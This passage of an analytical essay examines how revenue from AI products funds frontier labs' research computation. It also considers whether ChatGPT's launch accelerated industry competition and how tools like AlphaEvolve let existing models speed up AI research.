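| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | 48% |

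The last figure is disputed. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a Financial Times estimate of $13.5 billion for OpenAI's quarterly loss, which would lower the share to 43%. On either figure, OpenAI's customers now pay for about half of what the company does, while Anthropic's pay for nearly everything, including its research.

Operating losses also differ from cash burn, the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash it takes in. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 despite its small operating loss, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources cited in Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

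Investors have given Anthropic and OpenAI far more money than either has used so far. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. Its IPO brought in another $81 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Anthropic's customers have therefore paid for most of what it has spent. Investors' money matters more for the future purchases both companies have committed to.

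### From revenue to computation

Anthropic spent $433 million on computation and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's data analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

The commitments are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up the deals in Anthropic's prospectus and gets about $800 billion, to be paid between 2026 and 2036. The total includes spending caps and estimates, which is one reason other counts are lower. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) counts at least $518 billion and reports that roughly 80% of Anthropic's contractual obligations either cannot be canceled or must be paid even if it doesn't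 use the capacity. The five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue would cover two-thirds of that. OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion by the end of the decade and expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027.

Neither company could sign such contracts on its current income. Suppliers and investors accept them because they expect revenue to keep growing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case for whether a shortage of capital will slow the growth of AI compute, and concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate obstacle.

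Some of the capital also comes from companies that get it back as payment for computation. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to pay Google about $114.5 billion. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells it computation and resells its models. A supplier may invest partly to secure a large customer, so these investments are weaker evidence of confidence in future revenue than a pension fund's would be.

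In January 2026, Friar described a cycle at OpenAI in which computation produces stronger models, stronger models bring in more revenue, and revenue pays for the next round of computation. She wrote that the company's computing capacity and revenue had both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. This parallel growth doesn't show which causes which, since a company short of chips can also earn more by getting enough to serve its existing customers.

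Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computation, so more chips would have meant more sales. It also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, based on the demand it expects. Strong product sales today may therefore affect how much computation it can use for training in a year or more.

### Research, training and serving

Laboratories divide their computation between serving users, running experiments and training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024 and would spend about $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the 2024 figure combines a reported $3 billion for training models with an estimated $2 billion for research chips, whose cost OpenAI spreads over several years. Epoch AI put the cost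 of GPT-4.5's final training run slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4, so most of OpenAI's research budget must have gone to other work, such as experiments.

In the newer figures for Anthropic, the total cost of computation and the cost of serving customers come from the prospectus, and the other two rows are Tom's Hardware's estimates.

| Use of computation at Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
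|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Revenue grew 14-fold between these two periods, while computation for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. That computation's share of the total rose from about half to about two-thirds. This is the most direct evidence that a laboratory with successful products puts much of the proceeds into developing models. It does not show how much went to final training runs, because Anthropic doesn't publish that split. "Internal use" also includes staff using Claude for ordinary work.

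But more research money does not always lead to a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needed less computation for its final training than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's research spending had nearly doubled. New post-training methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and competitors such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding. On this account, commercial pressure produced a smaller model that was still stronger at coding and many other useful tasks. For the safety argument, growth in capability matters more than growth in size. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

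### Does serving users take chips away from training?

In the short run, it does. Anthropic runs its computation as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a chip can't train a model while it is answering a customer's question. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in April because Anthropic did not have enough capacity. Moving all the computation that served paying customers in the first half of 2026 to research would have increased Anthropic's research computation by about 40%.

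But it would have given up $16.29 billion in revenue. Each dollar of computation spent serving customers brought in nearly seven dollars, which could pay for several times as much computation later. Serving users therefore delays some training now but makes more possible later. This holds only for paying users. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The rest use chips without paying, although advertising has begun to bring in some money from them.

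If many customers stopped using Anthropic's models tomorrow because they objected to its research, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computing capacity it has already ordered, and it could use the idle chips for training. The boycott might briefly speed up the research it was meant to slow, until lower revenue led Anthropic to order less capacity.

The supply of chips also limits how much revenue can speed up training. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. While other companies hold most of the chips, laboratories with fast-growing revenue can expand by outbidding them. If the laboratories come to hold most of the supply, their growth will depend more on how quickly manufacturers make chips, and extra revenue will speed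 up training less.

### What a million dollars from an outside developer pays for

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a laboratory's models. Let S be this spending, c the share that goes on serving the company, f the share that goes on partner fees and marketing, and r the share of the remainder that the laboratory spends on research computation. The amount that reaches research computation is then

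S × (1 − c − f) × r.

Anthropic's accounts give rough values for each. In the first half of 2026, serving costs took about 15% of revenue, and sales, marketing and partner fees took about 19%, leaving 66%. Anthropic's remaining operating costs were about $11.4 billion, of which at least $5.93 billion, or 52%, was for computation for training, research and internal use. If Anthropic spends the company's payment like the rest of its income, about $343,000 of the $1 million goes to this kind of computation.

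How much Anthropic keeps from a sale depends partly on whether it sells directly or through a cloud company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies, which bill the customer and keep a fee. Fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year, which suggests that resellers keep up to about 35% of what their customers pay. The table compares the resulting amount with spending on research computation of $11.9 billion a year, which is double the first-half figure. The last column shows how long that amount would pay for all of Anthropic's research computation.

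| Case | Left after serving and fees | Share of that spent on research computation | Amount | Time it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average customer | 66% | 52% | $343,000 | 15 minutes |
| Through a cloud company | 50% | 52% | $260,000 | 12 minutes |
| Directly from Anthropic | 85% | 52% | $442,000 | 20 minutes |
| Directly, with everything left reinvested | 85% | 100% | $850,000 | 38 minutes |

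The effect on timing is even smaller. If research computation grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's total spending has, an extra 15 minutes' worth means it reaches any given level about 11 minutes sooner. This assumes the company's spending grows along with the budget. If the company kept spending $1 million a year, its share of the budget would soon shrink, and Anthropic's quarterly computing bill has already more than doubled since the first half of 2026.

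But a customer that spent $500 million a year would contribute about $172 million to research computation, or 1.4% of the total, and bring each level forward by nearly four days. Few customers are near that size. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more.

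These figures are averages, and the effect of one additional customer may be smaller. If Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, a new customer takes some capacity from existing ones, who reach their usage limits sooner and perhaps spend less. Total revenue then rises by less than $1 million. But unmet demand also gives Anthropic a reason to order more chips, and the calculation leaves out this effect on expectations.

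### What demand tells investors

Revenue also affects how much a laboratory can raise from investors. According to Your AI Reference (2026), Anthropic had a run rate of $47 billion in June 2026, shortly after it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That is about $1.40 of new investment for every dollar of annual revenue. If the same ratio applied to the company in the example, its $1 million a year would help Anthropic raise another $1.4 million. If half of that went to research computation, the contribution through investors would be about $700,000, twice the direct contribution.

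However, the direct contribution recurs every year, while the investment comes once per funding round. The ratio probably also overstates what one more customer adds. Investors pay for the laboratory's technology, its staff and its chance of dominating a huge market, most of which would be the same without that customer. If a laboratory had $47 billion in revenue, investors wouldn't notice $1 million less. Early customers of a new kind of product may have far more influence, because they show investors that a market exists. The investment that followed the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an example.

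OpenAI's funding round in late 2026 offers some evidence of how strongly investors react to revenue. After the reported run rate fell from $70 billion to $50 billion, OpenAI cut the round by $10 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker. The valuation fell by only 11%, although the run rate was 29% lower than investors had believed. Technology shares were also falling at the time, so the revenue figures may not explain the whole drop. Investors also had OpenAI's forecast of a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, though it was still far from that in November.

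Demand also affects how laboratories spend their product revenue. OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s. These figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, so they may exaggerate how quickly most businesses switch. People familiar with OpenAI's finances largely blame its slow sales since September on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. If customers leave as soon as a rival has a better model, a laboratory has to keep training new models to retain the revenue that pays for them.

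### Would the money have come from elsewhere?

Google and Meta can train frontier models with their advertising profits, and could continue even if nobody paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The total effect of AI revenue on progress is therefore smaller than one would infer from those two laboratories' accounts, but it is unlikely to be zero. Epoch AI credits revenue and funding with letting OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Without these two laboratories, Google would have fewer strong competitors and less reason to hurry. Google's shareholders also expect a return on its AI spending, and other companies' paying customers make that return look more plausible.

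A builder can reasonably reply that one product makes almost no difference, and the figures above support this for most products, though not for the largest coding assistants. Comparing the contribution with the benefit is still useful, because some products do far more good per dollar of model use than others. Penda's tool for clinicians cost about 4 cents per patient to run, so $1 million would pay for about 25 million patients. An agent that repeatedly rewrites the same code could use up the same sum and do much less good. The small size of each contribution is a weaker defence for someone who advises thousands of builders, or for a funder deciding whether to support application building as a field, because their choices affect many customers at once.

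Buying from a more careful developer could turn part of the payment into a benefit, if the developer spends it on safety research or uses its position to improve standards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate for one week. If the same 6% applied to the average customer's $343,000, about $21,000 would go to safety computation and $322,000 to everything else. Computation is a poor measure of safety work, much of which is people's time, and no comparable figure is available for OpenAI. The choice of supplier might still matter, but the buyer would need to believe that a dollar paid to Anthropic does less harm than one paid to a competitor. Anthropic's founders evidently believe this. Mowshowitz points out that, according to the prospectus, the company will not slow the pace of frontier development by itself.

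A builder who uses an open-weight model may pay the model's developer nothing. The invoicing firm could download Kimi and run it on rented chips, if the licence allowed this and the model was good enough. The money would then go to the data centre's owner and the chipmaker. Some of it would still support the growth of AI computation, but it would not go directly into a frontier laboratory's research budget. While chips are scarce, the firm would also be using some that a laboratory might otherwise have rented.

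## Did the ChatGPT launch start a race without a better model?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page where anyone could talk to a language model. Within ten weeks, Microsoft had announced an investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google had announced a rival chatbot. ChatGPT matters for the safety argument because OpenAI built it on a model family it was already selling. If the launch still led other companies to train stronger models sooner, then deployment work can speed up the development of more capable models without itself producing one.

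### What was new on 30 November

According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early in 2022. Developers could already pay to use other models in the series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used the same methods for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

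ChatGPT therefore had new weights, strictly speaking, but no new general ability. A speaker on the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* recalled that GPT-3.5 had been out for months and that the evaluation results looked the same. The new part was an interface that required less skill at prompting. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the service for developers were "fundamentally the same technology", apart from a possible small difference in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yet people reacted to them completely differently.

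OpenAI also had a much stronger model that it had not released. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Murati said the company was so excited about GPT-4 that it had put ChatGPT "in the rearview mirror". It returned to ChatGPT partly to collect feedback that would make GPT-4 safer and more reliable. Some of the team wanted to wait and launch the chatbot with GPT-4 inside it.

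Early tests gave little reason to expect success. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes testers who didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions, found it lacked the right data, and went back to the general one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted he hadn't known whether it would work, and Murati said the team was still worried a week before the launch that it wasn't good enough.

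Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, in a report quoted by the blogger Willison (2023), describe OpenAI employees betting on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced that it had reached a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know it had launched.

ChatGPT raised the strongest AI ability in wide use without improving on the best existing weights. It was free, needed no programming, and could answer follow-up questions. Mark Beccue, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, doubts that language models would have become popular without its interface. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the computing cost at a few cents per conversation. OpenAI could offer the service for free because investors were already covering its losses.

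### Google, Microsoft and the companies that followed

Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022. Search advertising brought in most of Google's revenue, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might replace a list of links. Google told one of its AI teams to prioritise a response to ChatGPT, according to a memo reported by CNBC and cited by Fortune (2023). According to Quartz, Google reportedly gave its team 100 days to build a competitor, and Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, described the aim as "quality over speed, but fast".

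Bove (2023) reports in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Google responded to ChatGPT on 6 February by announcing Bard, a chatbot based on its existing LaMDA model, and gave selected testers access before the public. Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers working on Bard told staff to move at "Bard speed".

Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, so it gained from ChatGPT's success. In January 2023 it announced a new investment in OpenAI, and the day after Google announced Bard, it announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was open about wanting to provoke Google. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he told The Verge in an interview quoted by Neuron Makers.

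Most of the early responses, like ChatGPT itself, used models that companies had trained before the launch.

| Date | Event | Did the model exist before ChatGPT's launch? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | Yes, LaMDA dates from 2021 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces the new Bing | Yes, an early version of GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Yes, apart from later safety training |
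| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude | An earlier version did |
| 16 March 2023 | Baidu, a Chinese search company, presents Ernie Bot | Baidu had earlier Ernie models |
| November 2023 | Elon Musk's company xAI announces Grok | No, xAI was founded in 2023 |

The first few months were therefore mainly a race to release products. This still changed the risk, because companies released strong models to the public sooner and with less preparation. The Week's *2023* notes that Google did not think Bard was ready for the public. In Google's first advertisement for Bard, the chatbot made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope.

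The competition soon extended to frontier training. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up the company's progress. The combined lab trained Gemini, which Google released that December. Musk also founded a new frontier developer that year, which led to training that might not otherwise have happened.

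Governments reacted more slowly than companies. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. In May the White House summoned the heads of leading AI companies, and Altman testified before the US Senate. The United Kingdom held an international summit on AI safety in November.

### The chatbot that Anthropic withheld

In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic did not release it because doing so might "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once a competitor had launched, Anthropic considered the race to have started and released Claude. He thinks the world "probably gained a few months" from the wait, and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in the consumer market because of it.

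*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents this decision as a costly signal. A costly signal is a statement or action that makes a promise more believable because the sender loses something by sending it, or would lose something by breaking the promise. Giving up customers is more convincing than announcing a concern for safety, because it shows that the company will sacrifice something. CSET calls Anthropic's loss an instalment cost, because the company would lose sales in the months and years after the decision.

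CSET contrasts this with OpenAI, which published a detailed system card about GPT-4's dangers to signal caution. But ChatGPT had already created a sense of urgency at other companies. Competitors looked for ways to shorten their safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a fast track for some products. CSET also suggests that OpenAI did not publish comparable safety tests for ChatGPT because customers were already using GPT-3.5. If so, the belief that an existing model adds no new danger may have contributed directly to the lack of preparation.

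Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Altman reportedly objected that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising a competitor, and the disagreement was part of the conflict that led to his brief removal in November 2023.

Anthropic's restraint may have been sincere but had little effect on others. It could serve as a signal only to people who knew about Claude, and in 2022 few people outside the industry did. Hao and Warzel reported that word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, which added to the pressure to launch. People who discussed the matter at the time also believed that details of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore have increased the pressure on OpenAI by building Claude, even though withholding it avoided putting more pressure on everyone else.

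Amodei's estimate of a few months is also hard to check, and he has an interest in making Anthropic look responsible. But his account fits the release dates. Claude came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so Anthropic did wait for a competitor to release first and didn't rush out a copy within weeks.

### Would the race have started anyway?

Similar competition could have started in several ways if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, Google had LaMDA, and Anthropic had Claude. According to Microsoft, OpenAI had shared its next model with the Bing team in the summer of 2022, so work on the new Bing probably began before ChatGPT became popular. It is unclear how much later the race would have begun, or whether it would have been as intense.

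Google's own account supports the view that ChatGPT's launch sped up its chatbot release, but only by a few months. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes Pichai as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line". He said it hadn't yet reached a standard that people would have accepted from Google. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, likewise said Google had hesitated because it did not think the technology was ready for a product. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* notes that, according to outside reports, the announcement had been expected in May 2023, three months later than it came, but that the original schedule is unknown.

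These statements come from executives explaining why a competitor beat them, so they may exaggerate how close Google was to launching. LaMDA had existed since 2021 without becoming a general product. If Google's managers were as worried about its reputation as Pichai and Hennessy suggest, they might have waited much longer than a few months without outside pressure.

The dates of the other launches give a range of possible delays:

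- If Microsoft would have announced the new Bing on the same day anyway, the public race would have started about ten weeks later.
- If GPT-4 had been the first to attract a mass audience, and OpenAI had kept to the same date, the delay would have been about three and a half months.
- If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for a further six months, and no other company had launched a successful chatbot first, the delay would have been nine or ten months.

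OpenAI at least asked about the last of these options. Before releasing GPT-4, it recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect what it called acceleration risk, meaning that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. The forecasters predicted that delaying the release another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, about seven months after training finished, having spent six months on safety work.

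That timetable is weak evidence against the claim that ChatGPT caused OpenAI to rush GPT-4. A rush should have made the period of safety work shorter than planned, but it lasted roughly the six months that Murati says the company had decided on beforehand. Competition may still have made a longer delay less attractive. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have released GPT-4 without Bard and Bing on the market.

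OpenAI wrote in the system card that, judging by recent deployments, a quiet launch may do little to limit acceleration when "novel accessible capabilities are concerned". The passage doesn't name ChatGPT, but the description fits. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a low-key research preview, and the quiet announcement made no difference once people could try it.

The presence of several companies limits what any one of them can achieve by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each have a 10% chance of launching a successful chatbot in any given month, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does is

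1 − 0.9³ = 27%,

so the first launch comes after an average of 3.7 months. If one company decides never to go first, the monthly chance falls to 19% and the average wait rises to 5.3 months. The company's restraint delays the race by about a month and a half. With only two companies at the start, the same decision would delay it by almost five months.

This calculation leaves out the pressure that competitors put on each other. A company that fears being second may launch earlier, which seems to have happened at OpenAI. The calculation also assumes that any launch would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. But Meta had released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, two weeks earlier, and withdrew its public demo after three days because it produced convincing falsehoods. Releasing a language model to the public was therefore not enough to have that effect, and a badly received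 chatbot might have made companies more cautious.

The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*, from early 2023, describes corporate laboratories as already in "an epic race for AI supremacy". OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared that Google, which had just bought DeepMind, would monopolise AI. The research rivalry was therefore much older than ChatGPT. The launch turned it into open competition for customers, probably a few months before something else would have.

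### Did investment, training and releases break from trend?

Starting the race only a few months earlier could still matter a great deal if it made later progress permanently faster. A lasting change should eventually show up in how much money companies raised, how much computation they used for training and how often they released models.

Investment changed most clearly. Microsoft had put about $3 billion into OpenAI before the launch, and the new agreement was worth up to $10 billion more. Investors also competed to buy OpenAI employees' shares in a sale that valued the company at a reported $29 billion. By Stanford University's count, private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, rose from about $3 billion in 2022 to about $25 billion in 2023, even as private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly.

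ChatGPT can't account for all of that increase. OpenAI was already raising money when it launched the chatbot, and it says the timing was a coincidence. Microsoft knew about GPT-4 and might have invested heavily because of that model alone. A few very large deals also make up much of the total. Still, ChatGPT gave investors their first evidence that tens of millions of ordinary people wanted to use a language model.

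Training computation shows no comparable jump. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train frontier models had grown about four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Models released in early 2023 could not have shown an effect, because companies had mostly trained them before the launch. Later models could have, but companies need time to order chips and build data centres, so an analysis that ends in early 2024 covers very little of the period in which the money ChatGPT brought in could have affected training computation.

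A steady trend in training growth might depend on the launch, because each year's training cost much more than the last. Kahn saw documents projecting that OpenAI would have less than $30 million in revenue in 2022 and spend $416 million on computing and data. If that spending had to triple every year, it would exceed $11 billion by 2025. Few investors would have supplied such sums to a company with almost no sales. At the time of Kahn's article, OpenAI forecast revenue of $1 billion for 2024, but its revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. If ChatGPT kept growth in training from slowing, a comparison of growth rates before and after the launch would miss that effect.

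This is less certain for Google and Meta, which could have kept funding training from their advertising profits. But Google's leaders were slow to turn the company's research into products until a competitor threatened its search business.

Releases became more frequent, but this may reflect smaller steps between models as well as faster progress. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 nearly three years later, while GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came out within six months of each other in 2025. But OpenAI also released InstructGPT and the GPT-3.5 models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and developers can now produce a new version through post-training alone.

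Individual decisions are more informative. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. Goldman reports that he delayed other work, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, and said OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week. By then, competition for ChatGPT's users was directly affecting how OpenAI used its resources, but in this case a competitor's stronger model had provoked the response.

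The launch seems to have brought the commercial race forward by between ten weeks and a year. It affected frontier training later, mostly through money. That effect was probably larger than a delay of a few months would suggest, but no trend separates it from the effect of GPT-4 and its successors.

### How ChatGPT fed into GPT-4

ChatGPT also contributed directly to a stronger model. OpenAI says it used feedback from ChatGPT users to improve GPT-4's behaviour. According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI also used data from earlier models such as ChatGPT to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). On OpenAI's internal tests, the released GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding hallucinations about the world in general, and 29 points higher at avoiding them when working from a given text.

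OpenAI doesn't say how much of that improvement came from ChatGPT's data, and GPT-4's better pre-training must account for some of it. A model that makes fewer false statements is safer in some ways, and it is also more useful and so more likely to attract customers. Feedback from ChatGPT therefore supported the safety purpose Murati described and made the next product more competitive, even though ChatGPT's own model was far from the frontier by then.

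### Public attention and safety policy

The launch also made far more people aware of AI and its risks. In *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, Capelouto (2023) credits ChatGPT with prompting both an "arms race" among large technology companies and calls to slow AI development. In March 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

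Some of this attention led to lasting institutions. The British government set up the taskforce that became AISI, whose cyber tests now provide some of the best evidence on the elicitation gap. A US executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests, but a later administration revoked it. European lawmakers had been discussing rules for general-purpose models before ChatGPT, and strengthened them considerably in 2023.

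These benefits, like the harms, count only to the extent that they would not have happened without ChatGPT. The pause letter appeared two weeks after GPT-4 and mentioned it by name, so GPT-4 might have prompted a similar letter without ChatGPT. Anyone who excuses the launch because rivals would soon have started the race has to accept that public concern would soon have followed too, just as a critic who blames ChatGPT for years of racing has to credit it with years of public attention.

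Companies reacted faster than regulators, though. Google announced a competing product 68 days after the launch, while the EU's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than two and a half years after it. If a product brings both reactions forward by three months, companies use the extra time long before regulators can.

Public attention might still be more useful if it comes while models are weak. People saw ChatGPT invent facts and give harmful advice at a time when no model could carry out a long cyberattack. If OpenAI and its competitors had kept their chatbots private until 2024, the first chatbot the public used might have been far more capable, leaving people even less time to adapt. This argument is weaker if the delay would also have slowed the training of that more capable system.

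### When could another product have the same effect?

ChatGPT shows that work on existing models can affect what other companies do. It changed Google's priorities and attracted investors without a more capable model, and OpenAI did not foresee this effect. OpenAI's employees knew the model well, yet their highest bet on how widely ChatGPT would be used was too low by at least a factor of ten. A developer's confidence that a product will stay small is therefore poor protection against racing, particularly if the product is free and open to everyone.

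Several conditions made the launch unusually influential. Few people had used a capable language model before, so a simple interface made a large amount of unused capability available at once. Competitors had chatbots they could bring to market within months. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, which according to Kahn brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022. OpenAI also had a stronger model ready, so investors impressed by ChatGPT could fund a company that was about to release something better.

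Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* describes Chinese technology companies rushing to build their own chatbots after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had similarly expected GPT-4's main international effect to be greater demand for competing products in other countries. A popular product can show companies that such demand exists, and they can start building towards the technology even if they cannot copy it immediately.

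Few products built today meet these conditions. Investors already know that people will pay for language models, and the leading developers have competed openly for almost four years. Penda's clinical tool doesn't threaten any frontier developer's main business, and the invoicing firm's assistant would be one more coding agent in a crowded market. A product would come closer if it made an existing ability easy to use in a field where large companies have working prototypes but no proof of demand. Its builder could ask who would feel forced to respond, whether they could respond by training a stronger model, and how soon they would have acted anyway.

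## What if existing models are applied to AI research?

ChatGPT sped up AI development because other companies and investors reacted to it. An existing model can also speed up development without involving customers, investors or rivals. If a developer puts its current model in a scaffold that finds faster training code, it can use the same chips to train the next model sooner or make it stronger. Using the scaffold then helps extend the frontier, even though building it doesn't. This is the most direct way that work on existing models can lead someone to train a stronger one sooner.

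### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a scaffold that uses Gemini models to search for better algorithms. Google has used it to improve the code that trains Gemini.

A person first supplies a working program, instructions and an evaluator, which is a separate program that scores candidates. Suppose the aim is to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying large matrices. The evaluator can check that the kernel gives the right answer and measure how long it takes. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

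1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini Flash, a fast model, suggests many changes to the code, while the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies more considered ones.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The best correct programs go into a database, from which AlphaEvolve draws the next prompts.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection also preserves some variety, for instance in the length and complexity of programs. This makes the search less likely to get stuck on one early idea. The models' weights do not change. The gains come from making many attempts at a task where a computer can reliably check for success.

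Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports these results from Google's own computing:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication kernel used by Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| A kernel for attention, a core operation in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| The scheduling of work in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
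| An arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary bits from the design of an upcoming chip |

The 23% speed-up saved only 1% because the kernel accounts for a small part of training. If a kernel takes up a share s of training time and becomes k times as fast, the share of training time saved is

s × (1 − 1/k).

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cut training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel originally took up about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5%. If training computation grows fourfold a year, a 1% saving brings each level of computation forward by less than three days.

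That is still a lot for one piece of code. A customer would have to spend about $350 million a year on Anthropic's models to add 1% to the company's research computation. The comparison is loose because final training runs use only part of a lab's research computation. But it shows how much more a research tool can contribute than an ordinary product.

The time AlphaEvolve saves engineers may matter more in the long run than the one-off gain from a faster kernel, because a faster way of improving kernels can speed up many later gains. Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. These are the company's own figures, and its engineers might have found the same improvements later without AlphaEvolve.

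### How much AI research do models now do?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures of AI's role in AI research in September 2026. Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of the areas measured.

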